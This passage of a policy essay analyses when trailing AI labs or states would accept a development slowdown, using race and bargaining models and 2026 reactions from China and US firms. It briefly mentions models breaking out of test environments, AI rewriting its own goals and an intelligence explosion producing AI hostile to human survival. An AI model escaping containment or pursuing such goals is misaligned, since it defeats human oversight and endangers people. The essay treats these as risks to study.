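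Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values for its parameters. In about a fifth of the runs, the two economies converged. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich per person within 20 years. In the rest, the economies diverged slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer at the end. AI progress was self-reinforcing (λ was positive) in 96% of the runs with a 100-fold gap.

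In this model, whether a lead lasts depends on the feedback and hardly at all on the length of the head start. About a fifth of runs converged whether the head start was 3 months or 24. The longer head start did make extreme gaps more common, raising their share from 46% to 62% of runs when investment responded quickly.

These percentages are not real-world odds, because they depend on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose. He draws λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so more than 60% of the runs have self-reinforcing progress from the start. He has no historical evidence for β or ρ, and varies both from 0 to 1. Even at the model's fastest rate of copying, halving a gap would take more than two years, whereas Li Gan's estimate of how much Chinese labs borrow implies that diffusion alone would halve a capability gap in about five months. Sytsma's rate covers technology across a whole economy, so the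 two quantities aren't the same, but the comparison suggests the model may be too pessimistic about followers while they can still borrow.

Anthropic's *2028* is largely about stopping China from using American chips and models to catch up. It describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and blocks distillation, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind, while China puts them to use faster across its economy and army.

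Anthropic expects a lead to reinforce itself because labs with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and because AI is starting to help build its successors. But its paper also says that America will lose its advantage if smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation continue to help China, so the lead will last only if the government defends it. Anthropic is among the companies this defence would protect, so its forecast should be treated with some caution, though China's use of these methods is well documented. The paper also describes a continuing contest with no finish line. If that is right, no single win settles it, and a competitor that is behind this year can still compete the next.

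### Falling costs and imitation

Any given AI capability quickly becomes cheap. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

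The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold a year, compared with 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for something new, until competitors and better technology bring the price down. The reward for being first therefore seems short-lived. The exact rate of decline is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another team's estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

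Competitors can also imitate frontier models quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. It concludes that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage if its level of capability stayed fixed.

But falling costs don't necessarily help followers. Both models in the science-test example came from OpenAI, so the leader had undercut itself. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they seem, because frontier developers are also making each level of performance cheaper. A follower that matches last year's best model may find that the leader now sells the same performance for less.

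A follower can match each of the leader's capabilities within six months and still be second for ten years. In medicine or translation, it gets each improvement six months late, which is a modest disadvantage. In cyberattacks, however, its rival always has something it can't yet match. The evidence on costs and copying shows that leads in particular capabilities are short, but not that the order of competitors changes.

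Fast imitation reassures a follower less during a freeze, because a capability that would have been exclusive to the leader for six months stays exclusive for the whole freeze and then for the time it takes to catch up. If imitation is fast, a short freeze does a follower little harm, but a long one can still do significant harm.

### When the order is still open

A more durable lead gives a follower more reason to resist a freeze, but only while the follower still has a chance of first place. If leads fade, the follower gives up little by accepting a short freeze, because it can catch up afterwards. If the leader is already pulling away for good, the follower has no chance of first place to lose, and a freeze may be its best outcome. In Sytsma's model, a trailing country that waits until the leader is five times as rich before acting usually fails if AI progress is self-reinforcing. A medium-strength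 attempt to restrict the leader's progress, chips and investment then prevents a 100-fold gap in only 6% of runs, compared with 68% when progress is not self-reinforcing. An early freeze that really bound the leader would greatly benefit a country in that position.

Resistance to a slowdown should be strongest when competitors expect a lead to become permanent soon but don't yet know who will hold it. A small lead could then be worth as much as a large one, and a freeze would deny the follower time in which it might have moved ahead. The leading American labs are probably close to this situation. They are months apart at most, and their resources are changing fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

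China's position is harder to judge. If its leaders believed Anthropic's forecast of a lead of 12 to 24 months, a freeze now, while the gap is smaller, would look attractive. They would still have to worry about overhang, since American companies could keep earning money from existing models during the freeze and spend it on chips. They might also do something much more dangerous than accept a freeze. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American projects before their advantage became lasting.

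## When a trailing competitor would accept a slowdown

Any follower has a reason to accept a freeze, because the race might end in disaster for everyone. A follower that expects to fall further behind has a second reason. A short formula shows when these reasons outweigh the lost chance of finishing first.

### The acceptance condition

Let V be what finishing first is worth to the follower, and v what finishing second is worth. Let p be the follower's chance of finishing first, and q the chance of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing. A small r marks the chances in a race, a small s marks them under a slowdown, and t is any payment or other benefit the follower gets for joining. It should accept when

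(1 − qₛ) × [pₛV + (1 − pₛ)v] + t > (1 − qᵣ) × [pᵣV + (1 − pᵣ)v].

Apart from t, each side is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the average value of the place the follower can then expect.

In a hypothetical example, first place is worth 100, second place 40, and catastrophe 0. If catastrophe is avoided, the follower has a 30% chance of winning a race and a 10% chance of winning under a slowdown, so its expected payoff is 58 in the race and 46 under the slowdown. The slowdown cuts the risk of catastrophe to 5%, which makes it worth 0.95 × 46 = 43.7 to the follower. The race is worth 58 × (1 − p), where p is the chance that it ends in catastrophe. Without payment, the follower accepts the slowdown only if p is more than about 25%. If second place is worth 80, the threshold drops to about 9%.

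Now suppose that second place is worth 40 and the race carries a 15% risk. The follower loses 5.6 by accepting a slowdown. The leader gains 19.6, because the risk falls and its chance of winning rises from 70% to 90%. Any payment of between 5.6 and 19.6 from the leader to the follower would make both better off.

A bargain of this kind exists whenever a slowdown lowers the risk. The two sides' payoffs add up to (1 − q)(V + v), which does not depend on their chances of winning. Rank affects only how they divide the gain, which is 14 here. If the slowdown leaves the chances of winning unchanged (pₛ = pᵣ), both sides gain without any payment, however small the fall in risk.

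Slowdowns that change the odds only moderately also benefit both sides without either paying the other. At a 15% race risk, this holds for any design that leaves the follower a 20% to 44% chance of finishing first. If a ceiling brought the two level, the follower would gain 17.2 but the leader would lose 3.2, so the leader, rather than the follower, would refuse.

The proposed remedies change different terms. Compensation raises t, and staggered caps raise pₛ. Shared access to models raises v, because the second-place competitor then gets much of what the leader has, and it may also raise pₛ. Compute pooling raises pₛ if it gives the follower chips it lacked, and raises v if the winner has to share the proceeds.

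The formula leaves out the loss from waiting longer for AI's benefits. It also assumes that if one competitor refuses to slow down, everyone races. But a small lab may expect the others to slow down even if it refuses, which makes staying out more tempting, as it is for a small member of a cartel.

### How bad is second place?

Much depends on v. In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that v is fairly high for states with nuclear weapons. North Korea has 2% of China's population and 7% of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by either. To undo that protection, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely,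 because thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right the first time, and nobody could test the whole plan in advance.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) likewise doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage over the losers. But security from invasion is only part of what a government wants. North Korea has that security, yet few governments would consider its position a good second place. In the same RAND collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, even if they are wrong. A government that wrongly expects second place to mean subjugation will still refuse a freeze.

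### Gaining and slipping

If a freeze lasts long enough to settle the order, a follower's chance of first place depends on its position when the freeze begins, whereas in a race it depends more on whether the follower is catching up. The table compares four hypothetical followers, keeping the other numbers as before (first place worth 100, second place 40, and a 5% risk under the freeze).

| Follower | Chance of first place under the freeze | Chance of first place in a race | Accepts unpaid if race risk is above |
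|---|---|---|---|
| Close behind, gaining | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Close behind, slipping | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Far behind, gaining | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Far behind, slipping | 10% | 2% | 0% |

How far behind the follower is changes the threshold by only five percentage points. Whether it is slipping matters much more, because a slipping follower would accept a freeze even if racing were perfectly safe, whether it is close or far behind. The leader then needs persuading, and would freeze only if the race risk were above 18% when the follower is close, or 10% when it is far behind.

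A short freeze barely changes these odds, so a trailing lab that is catching up loses something only if its momentum is temporary. For example, a lab that is catching up because of a new method may find after a year's freeze that its rivals have worked out the method too.

China could be either kind of follower, because estimates conflict on whether the gap is closing, and they change quickly. Its government could therefore change its mind about a freeze within a few months, even if its view of the danger stayed the same.

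### What the race models add

So far the chances have been fixed numbers, but in a real race they depend on what the competitors do. Economists have studied this since the patent-race models of the 1980s. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole showed in 1983 that a firm with a tiny head start can make its rival give up at once if the rival can't leapfrog it. If leapfrogging is possible, because research has several stages or firms can't see each other's progress, the follower keeps competing. Harris and Vickers found in 1987 that leaders try harder than followers, and that both try harder as the gap narrows.

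A follower that can't leapfrog has a pᵣ close to zero, so it loses almost nothing by accepting a freeze. AI looks more like a race where followers can leapfrog, since labs hide their best models and followers can borrow from leaders. Trailing labs therefore have something to lose from a freeze. But these models leave out q, because they describe patent races, which harm nobody except the loser.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) includes the risk of disaster in its model of an AI race. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. In the invented example, where second place is worth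 40% of first, e is 0.6.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and one leads by Δ. If the leader's safety, meaning its chance of avoiding disaster, is s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. That is also its expected payoff, counting a safe win as 1. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), where e is how much less it values a safe win by the leader than one of its own. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so a leader that is any safer than this tempts the follower to overtake. With e at 0.6 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.5, and the race has an even chance of ending in disaster. With a lead of 0.6 or more, the leader can be completely safe without tempting the follower to overtake.

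A wide gap is therefore safe in this model, and anything that narrows it makes the race more dangerous. Followers like ceilings because they narrow the gap, but if a ceiling later collapsed, the race that followed would be closer and so more dangerous. More competitors usually raise the risk too. If e is 0.6, capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no team knows any team's capability, the risk is 17% with two teams and 67% with five.

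In the draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a gap can also be more dangerous than a close race. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time, and in each period they choose whether to use it or wait until they understand it better. Using the most powerful version they can build gives them the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of a shared disaster. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower's technology is poor, the follower waits, and the risk of disaster rises if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the follower's technology is good enough to win with, the follower gambles. The risk then falls if it catches up, because it can compete more safely.

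The two models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about who can win a race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader always wins when capabilities are public, so the follower's threat matters but the follower never acts on it. In Stafford and colleagues' model, an inferior technology sometimes wins. This seems more realistic for military uses of AI, where deploying first may matter more than having the better model. If so, a freeze that leaves a hostile and capable state slightly behind puts it in the position where it would most want to gamble afterwards.

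Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the danger, because states may then use versions they would otherwise have avoided. Safety research during a slowdown may therefore lower qₛ by less than the researchers hope.

#### Models in which competitors can stop

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. If a state that races wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. The odds of winning are the same when both pause as when both race, so the model leaves out the rank-order effect. Even so, the follower is much harder to keep in the agreement, because it gains more by cheating than the leader does.

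Their formulas show this for two hostile states where the leader has an 88% chance of winning. Racing while the other pauses would raise the leader's chance to 97% and the follower's from 12% to 38%. The leader would rather keep to the pause. The follower would keep to it only if it thinks catastrophe is so bad that losing safely is worth at least 78 on a scale where catastrophe is worth 0 and winning is worth 100.

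*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap. A firm's profits rise at rate α as it advances and fall at rate β as its rival advances.

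What happens depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the point where capability and safety are level:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level will not keep to a safe pace.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing can each sustain themselves, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can sustain itself and an all-out race cannot.

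With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case at 0.9, where the leader is level with safety and the follower is behind. The leader waits if it expects the follower to pace with it after catching up. If it expects the follower to keep racing, it races, because racing is worth 0.3448 and waiting is worth 0.3396.

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the follower goes at full speed until it catches up with the leader, and then the two firms pace together. So the slowdown that holds without outside enforcement is a ceiling that rises as safety improves, and it requires the leader to give up its lead. This is good evidence for preferring ceilings to freezes when nobody can enforce a contract, though the model gives both firms the same top speed, which overstates how fast a follower with a ninth of the chips could go. If safety is too far behind,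 the leader races forever instead of waiting for the follower.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma. Each side would rather stop if the other stops, so the problem is to convince each that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Fudenberg and Koh's middle range fits the description of a trust dilemma. Roussel and colleagues' follower often doesn't, since it would sometimes race even if certain that the leader had stopped.

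*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It finds that a catastrophe that hits everyone equally doesn't restrain anyone, because the loss is the same in every player's calculation and cancels out. Players may rush to deploy even when they expect to lose on average by doing so. This is plausible when each competitor thinks somebody will build the dangerous system anyway. In the acceptance condition, that belief makes qₛ equal to qᵣ, so a follower would stop only if it were paid or its position were slipping. A binding agreement is different because joining it changes the risk.

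### Why an available bargain can fail

In 1995, Fearon asked why states fight wars when both would save lives and money by agreeing on the likely result beforehand. His two main answers were that each side has private information it may lie about, and that each may be unable to convince the other that it will keep the bargain. Both problems apply to bargaining over the 14 units of gain in the example above.

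#### Private information

The follower knows its own prospects best, and it has a reason to exaggerate them. It needs a payment of 5.6 to accept a slowdown if its chance of winning is 30%, but 10.7 if its chance is 40%. If the leader can't tell which is true, offering 10.7 secures a deal either way. Offering 5.6 is cheaper but leads to a race if the follower really has the higher chance. In this example, the leader does better with the low offer if it is more than about 73% sure that the follower is bluffing. It will sometimes be wrong, and the two will then race even though both would have preferred a deal.

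Leaders also hide their progress, and Fudenberg and Koh extend their analysis to firms whose progress becomes visible only when they release a model. A firm that cheats during a delay of L builds up a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can respond, where g is the speed at which safety advances, as a fraction of full speed. If the delay is six months and g is one half, the lead equals three months of work at full speed. A longer delay makes cheating more attractive, so Fudenberg and Koh recommend placing outside evaluators in the labs, which is also the first step of Amodei's plan.

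Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about openness. In their two-team example, the risk rises from 17% to 48% if each team knows both teams' capabilities. But their teams can use this knowledge only to race harder when they find they are close, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model use it to detect cheating. It therefore seems sensible to agree on a slowdown before publishing detailed comparisons of rivals' secret progress, or at least at the same time.

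#### Disagreement about the risk

The two sides may also honestly disagree about q, the race risk. If the leader puts it at 30% and the follower at 10%, the leader expects to gain 31.9 from the slowdown and the follower expects to lose 8.5. They can still make a deal, but the leader has to offer more than it would if it could convince the follower that the risk is 30%.

Convincing the follower is difficult because the leader would want a freeze even if it didn't lower the risk. If the risk is 5% either way, the leader gains 11.4 from its better odds of winning, and the follower loses the same amount. When the leader warns of disaster, the follower can't easily tell whether it is concerned or self-interested. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics of AI regulation, including Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz, who warn that it could mainly protect the firms already in the lead.

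Evidence that the follower can check for itself, such as test results on the leader's unreleased models, would help. So would a sacrifice that only a worried leader would make. Anthropic's six-week delay is such a sacrifice, but a small one if the forecasters are right that it gains little time.

#### The commitment problem

Even if both sides agree on all the numbers, a bargain that benefits both can fail because one side will later have the power and motive to break it. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that this commitment problem explains many wars better than private information does, especially when power is about to shift quickly.

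Suppose the leader promises the follower 10 units in yearly instalments. At first, leaving to race would give the follower a 30% chance of winning and be worth 49.3. As the slowdown takes effect, that chance falls towards 10%, at which point racing is worth only 39.1, less than the 43.7 the follower gets from staying in the slowdown without payment. The follower can then no longer credibly threaten to leave, so the leader can stop paying.

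The follower might therefore ask for all the money at the start. But once it had the money, it would still do better by racing (49.3) than by slowing down (43.7), so the leader would not pay. Neither timing works without a court or other outside enforcer.

If the follower were paid in small instalments as its position weakened, either side could cheat the other of only one instalment. On these numbers, the follower needs slightly more than half a unit for each percentage point its chance of winning a race falls, until that chance reaches 19%. After that, it would stay in the slowdown without further payment. But the two sides would have to agree on how far the follower's chance had fallen, and it is hard to see how they could measure it.

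*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), also a draft, finds the same problem in a model where the leader pays the follower to do no research. As the gap widens, the leader has less and less reason to pay. The follower foresees this, so it refuses the deal at the start. Sharing technology can work where cash fails because it keeps the gap constant, so the follower can still credibly threaten to resume racing.

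Even a technology deal may require the gap between leader and follower to be the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the two sides cooperate only when the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. A follower that is one discovery behind would rather try to win, and a leader that is three or more ahead is safe enough to keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager find this pattern when the prize for winning is large and smaller advances bring moderate benefits, which fairly describes how many governments see AI. A leader that waits to negotiate until it is far ahead may no longer have a reason to offer terms the follower would accept.

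A ceiling shifts the commitment problem to the follower, which has to promise not to race ahead once it has caught up. By then it will be stronger than it has ever been, so the leader will want some protection before it agrees to wait.

### Can anyone estimate the risk?

This analysis depends on q, which nobody knows. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers, whose results vary widely. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. Between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. These are opinions about the risk from AI in general, but the acceptance condition depends on how much a particular slowdown would change that risk, which is harder to estimate.

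The objection is right that no single figure deserves much trust. But a government that decides to race has also made a judgement about q, by deciding that the risk is too low to justify stopping. Leaving the number out only makes that judgement harder to check. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has sliders that let readers enter their own estimate of the risk and see what follows, which is a reasonable way to use a disputed number.

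A follower can often decide whether to accept a slowdown without knowing exactly how much it would reduce the risk. If the follower is falling further behind, it may accept a freeze at any level of risk. If the slowdown leaves its chances of winning unchanged, it only has to believe that the risk will fall. In the main example, where the follower is catching up, the slowdown must raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by a factor of 1.26 (the ratio of 58 to 46). If second place is worth 80, a factor of 1.05 is enough.

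The risk estimate matters most for a follower that is catching up and would lose a lot by finishing second. It would refuse a slowdown under most of the survey figures if its threshold were 25%, but would accept under many of them if its threshold were 9%. Negotiators may find it easier to lower the threshold than to agree on the risk. If both sides accepted Roussel and colleagues' 15%, the follower in the example would join without payment as long as second place was worth more than about 62.

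## What trailing labs and governments have said and done

A follower that is gaining on the leader has good reason to refuse a freeze, but it is harder to establish whether real followers refuse for that reason. In September 2026, American calls to slow down drew quick replies from China, some of which accused the leaders of protecting their own position. Most of these accusations came from commentators in one state-backed newspaper. The Foreign Ministry avoided the argument, and several prominent Chinese experts gave other reasons.

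### The Chinese government

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed it the same weekend. On Monday, a Reuters reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about the three men's calls and about Amodei's view that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger the United States. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered that all parties should promote "open and inclusive" AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper its governance, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*. He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. By "fear-mongering" he may have meant fear of AI or fear of China, since the question covered both.

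Bloomberg asked him to clarify, and his answer in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* was milder. He said that China puts equal emphasis on development and security, and that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". He also pointed to version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the authorities had released the day before. In *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, Guo adds that no country or company can develop effective solutions alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel. He politely rebuffs a plan from an American company, but he objects to who writes the rules and doesn't mention China being kept in second place.

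China's commerce ministry may have made a harsher remark. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes the ministry as calling the essay "further proof" of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony in AI". Stan took the quote from the Global Times, which was campaigning against the essay. If the ministry did say this, it came much closer to the rank argument than the Foreign Ministry did.

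China's actions point towards more development. In a July speech in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called for global governance of AI and objected to the "overstretching" of national security (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*). On the weekend of Amodei's essay, Xi was in New Delhi, offering the BRICS group of emerging economies an open-source AI community. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, had already found no sign in July that Beijing wanted to slow down.

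This is a refusal in practice, though China has had no detailed offer to refuse, since Amodei's plan leaves coordination with it until last.

### The charge that leaders are protecting their position

The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026). Over the next few days, the Global Times interviewed several Chinese analysts who agreed.

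Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) that a leader that is finding it harder to stay ahead will "want everyone else to slow down". In Ma's view, American companies had become nervous as they watched Chinese models improve quickly. Ma also predicted that no company would really slow down, since each wanted to keep going while the others stopped.

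In the Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), Liu Dian of Fudan University expected rules requiring safety tests and audits to slow competitors more than leaders, because big companies can absorb the cost and small ones can't. In the same article, Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, accused the front-runners of turning short-term leads into "lasting institutional barriers". Xiang Ligang, whom Stan quotes, objected mainly to Amodei's demands for tighter controls on chips and models. Xiang said Amodei admits that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

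Of the three, only Ma is describing the rank-order effect of a freeze, while Liu and Xiang object to measures that would widen the gap. Help with compliance costs might satisfy Liu, and looser chip controls might satisfy Xiang. Even with both, Ma's objection would remain if everyone had to stop where they were.

Critics could point to Amodei's own statements. He had promised that the United States could pace AI development without losing its lead, and he wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". Such statements may reassure US senators, but in Beijing they read as an admission that pacing is meant to preserve the American lead.

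The Global Times also cited the companies' actions in its argument. Amodei's essay appeared a day after news that Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public. The company had recently agreed to spend $35 billion with the cloud provider Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion with Amazon. OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, that month.

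All this shows that the companies were still racing, but it is only weak evidence that their fears were insincere. A company with sincere fears that believed it could not safely stop alone would also keep buying chips until the others agreed to stop.

Ma's prediction was also slightly too strong, because Anthropic has since delayed a training run. Kanchwala reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Altman says OpenAI has slowed its internal development too, to its real competitive disadvantage. But Ma was nearly right if Anthropic's delay gains as little time as the AI Futures Project estimates.

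The newspaper chose whom to interview, so the number of analysts who agreed with Ma matters little. The charge has also come from the United States. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the rules that suit it, and told the proposal's supporters to stop pretending their motive was purely altruistic.

#### American officials who oppose a slowdown

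Qi's article goes further, claiming that the Americans who oppose a slowdown have the same motive as those who propose one. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said on 15 September that the United States would lose its competitive edge to China under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted labs held accountable for what they create but thought it important to stay ahead of China.

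Both camps promise to keep America in front. If supporting a slowdown and opposing one are both taken as proof of wanting to stay ahead, neither position is useful evidence of motive. The camps differ about what China would do. Johnson assumed that China would keep going, while Amodei hopes to bring it into a slowdown later. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

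### Other Chinese arguments against slowing down

Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, said on 17 September that American labs have so much computing power that they may perceive risks Chinese labs cannot. Chinese labs may therefore need to "speed up their pace" until they can perceive those risks too, he said in Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier* (2026), adding that development and risk have to be balanced. In Huawei's own version of the interview, reprinted by IT之家 as *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026), Xu also says that most Chinese models are open, so their progress is fairly visible, while perhaps only the American labs know how advanced their own models are.

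Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab partly agrees. In remarks that Stan (2026) repeats in *‘Speed up their pace’*, Qian said that people in American labs may see more dangerous things because progress in the United States is faster and nearer the frontier.

Xu's argument depends on China being behind, but his complaint is about missing evidence. A lab that has never seen a model break out of a test environment will naturally rate the risk of a race lower than a lab that has. Not every lab has to build such a model to find out, though, because American labs could show Chinese researchers what they have seen. OpenAI took a step toward this in the week Xu spoke, when it promised to regularly disclose unexpected behaviour by its models.

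Huawei also has a commercial interest in faster AI development, though that probably explains little here. As the main Chinese supplier of AI computing equipment, it would gain customers, but Xu said the same day that it could not make enough equipment for the customers it already had.

#### The Hong Kong forum

Chinese experts discussed the subject again on 2 December, at a Hong Kong forum on AI governance that the South China Morning Post covered. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him at greater length, opposing restrictions that hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another".

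According to Kanchwala, Gao would still restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei's proposed speed limit targets something similar, AI that improves AI, so the two may disagree more about whether everything else should also slow down than about which systems are dangerous.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, came closer to making the charge in the Global Times. He said evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful figures with vested interests. But he also praised civil aviation for combining strict safety rules with innovation, and wanted companies to be required to report AI accidents. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it.

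Kanchwala's headline calls these men "Chinese leaders", which overstates their authority, since they are academics and advisers. Gao's view is common among people with influence on Chinese policy, but a country in first place could hold it just as easily.

#### Distrust and doubt about superintelligence

Distrust can also block a deal, even between equals. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears Americans argue that the United States must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. Ma makes much the same argument from the other side, claiming that American companies would keep running while others stopped. Analysts told CBS News, in *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, that the race risks driving humanity "off a cliff".

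Many Chinese developers may doubt the danger. According to Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, they dismiss the American alarm as hypocrisy and mean to overtake the United States. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. A company with that outlook would see little reason to slow down even if it didn't care about its rank.

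### Cooperation between China and the United States

Chinese officials and researchers have been much more willing to cooperate on safety than to discuss a slowdown. When Xi and Donald Trump met in Washington in September, the two countries announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. By December it was unclear whether either was working. Kanchwala writes that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng do not seem to have held a follow-up meeting on them at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November.

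Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. The Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs.

Three days before that meeting, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an article warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and it may express only the journal's view.

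People in China have given such warnings before. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many of them, including a statement to the UN Security Council by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that AI could cause human extinction. *Beyond the AI race*, a commentary from Tsinghua University's CISS, argues that the two leading AI powers share a responsibility to cooperate and should discuss safety standards, risk evaluation and crisis communication. Reuters reports that the Chinese government is drafting a compulsory safety standard for AI agents.

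China is therefore hard to call indifferent to the danger. But everything it has agreed to or proposed would leave both countries free to advance as fast as they like. Neither an incident hotline nor a rule about humans and weapons affects who is ahead. This record is consistent with a government that wants safety but refuses to be stuck in second place. It is also consistent with a government that accepts measures that require little sacrifice and avoids those that require more, or with two governments that have barely begun to talk.

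### Companies ahead and behind

At first sight, companies fit the rank argument fairly well, since the chief executives who called for pacing ran three of the top four companies on the Arena leaderboard in March.

| Company | Position in 2026 | Response to the calls for a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First on Arena in March | Proposed pacing |
| xAI | Second in March, 8 points behind | Musk wrote "Dario is right" |
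| OpenAI | Fourth in March, 22 points behind; released GPT-6 Astra in September | Altman backed pacing |
| Meta | 168 points behind in March | Its chief scientist signed the employees' petition |
| Zhipu | Made the best open model in March, 49 points behind the best closed one | Wants its next model to be "fully self-training" |
| Nvidia | Sells chips to most of the labs | Its chief executive opposed new safety laws |
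| Huawei | Sells chips to Chinese labs | Xu said Chinese labs may need to speed up |

But the companies with the best models are also the first to see what those models can do. If Qian is right that danger is easier to see from the frontier, leading companies would call for a slowdown before trailing ones even if nobody cared about rank. The pattern in the table supports both explanations equally.

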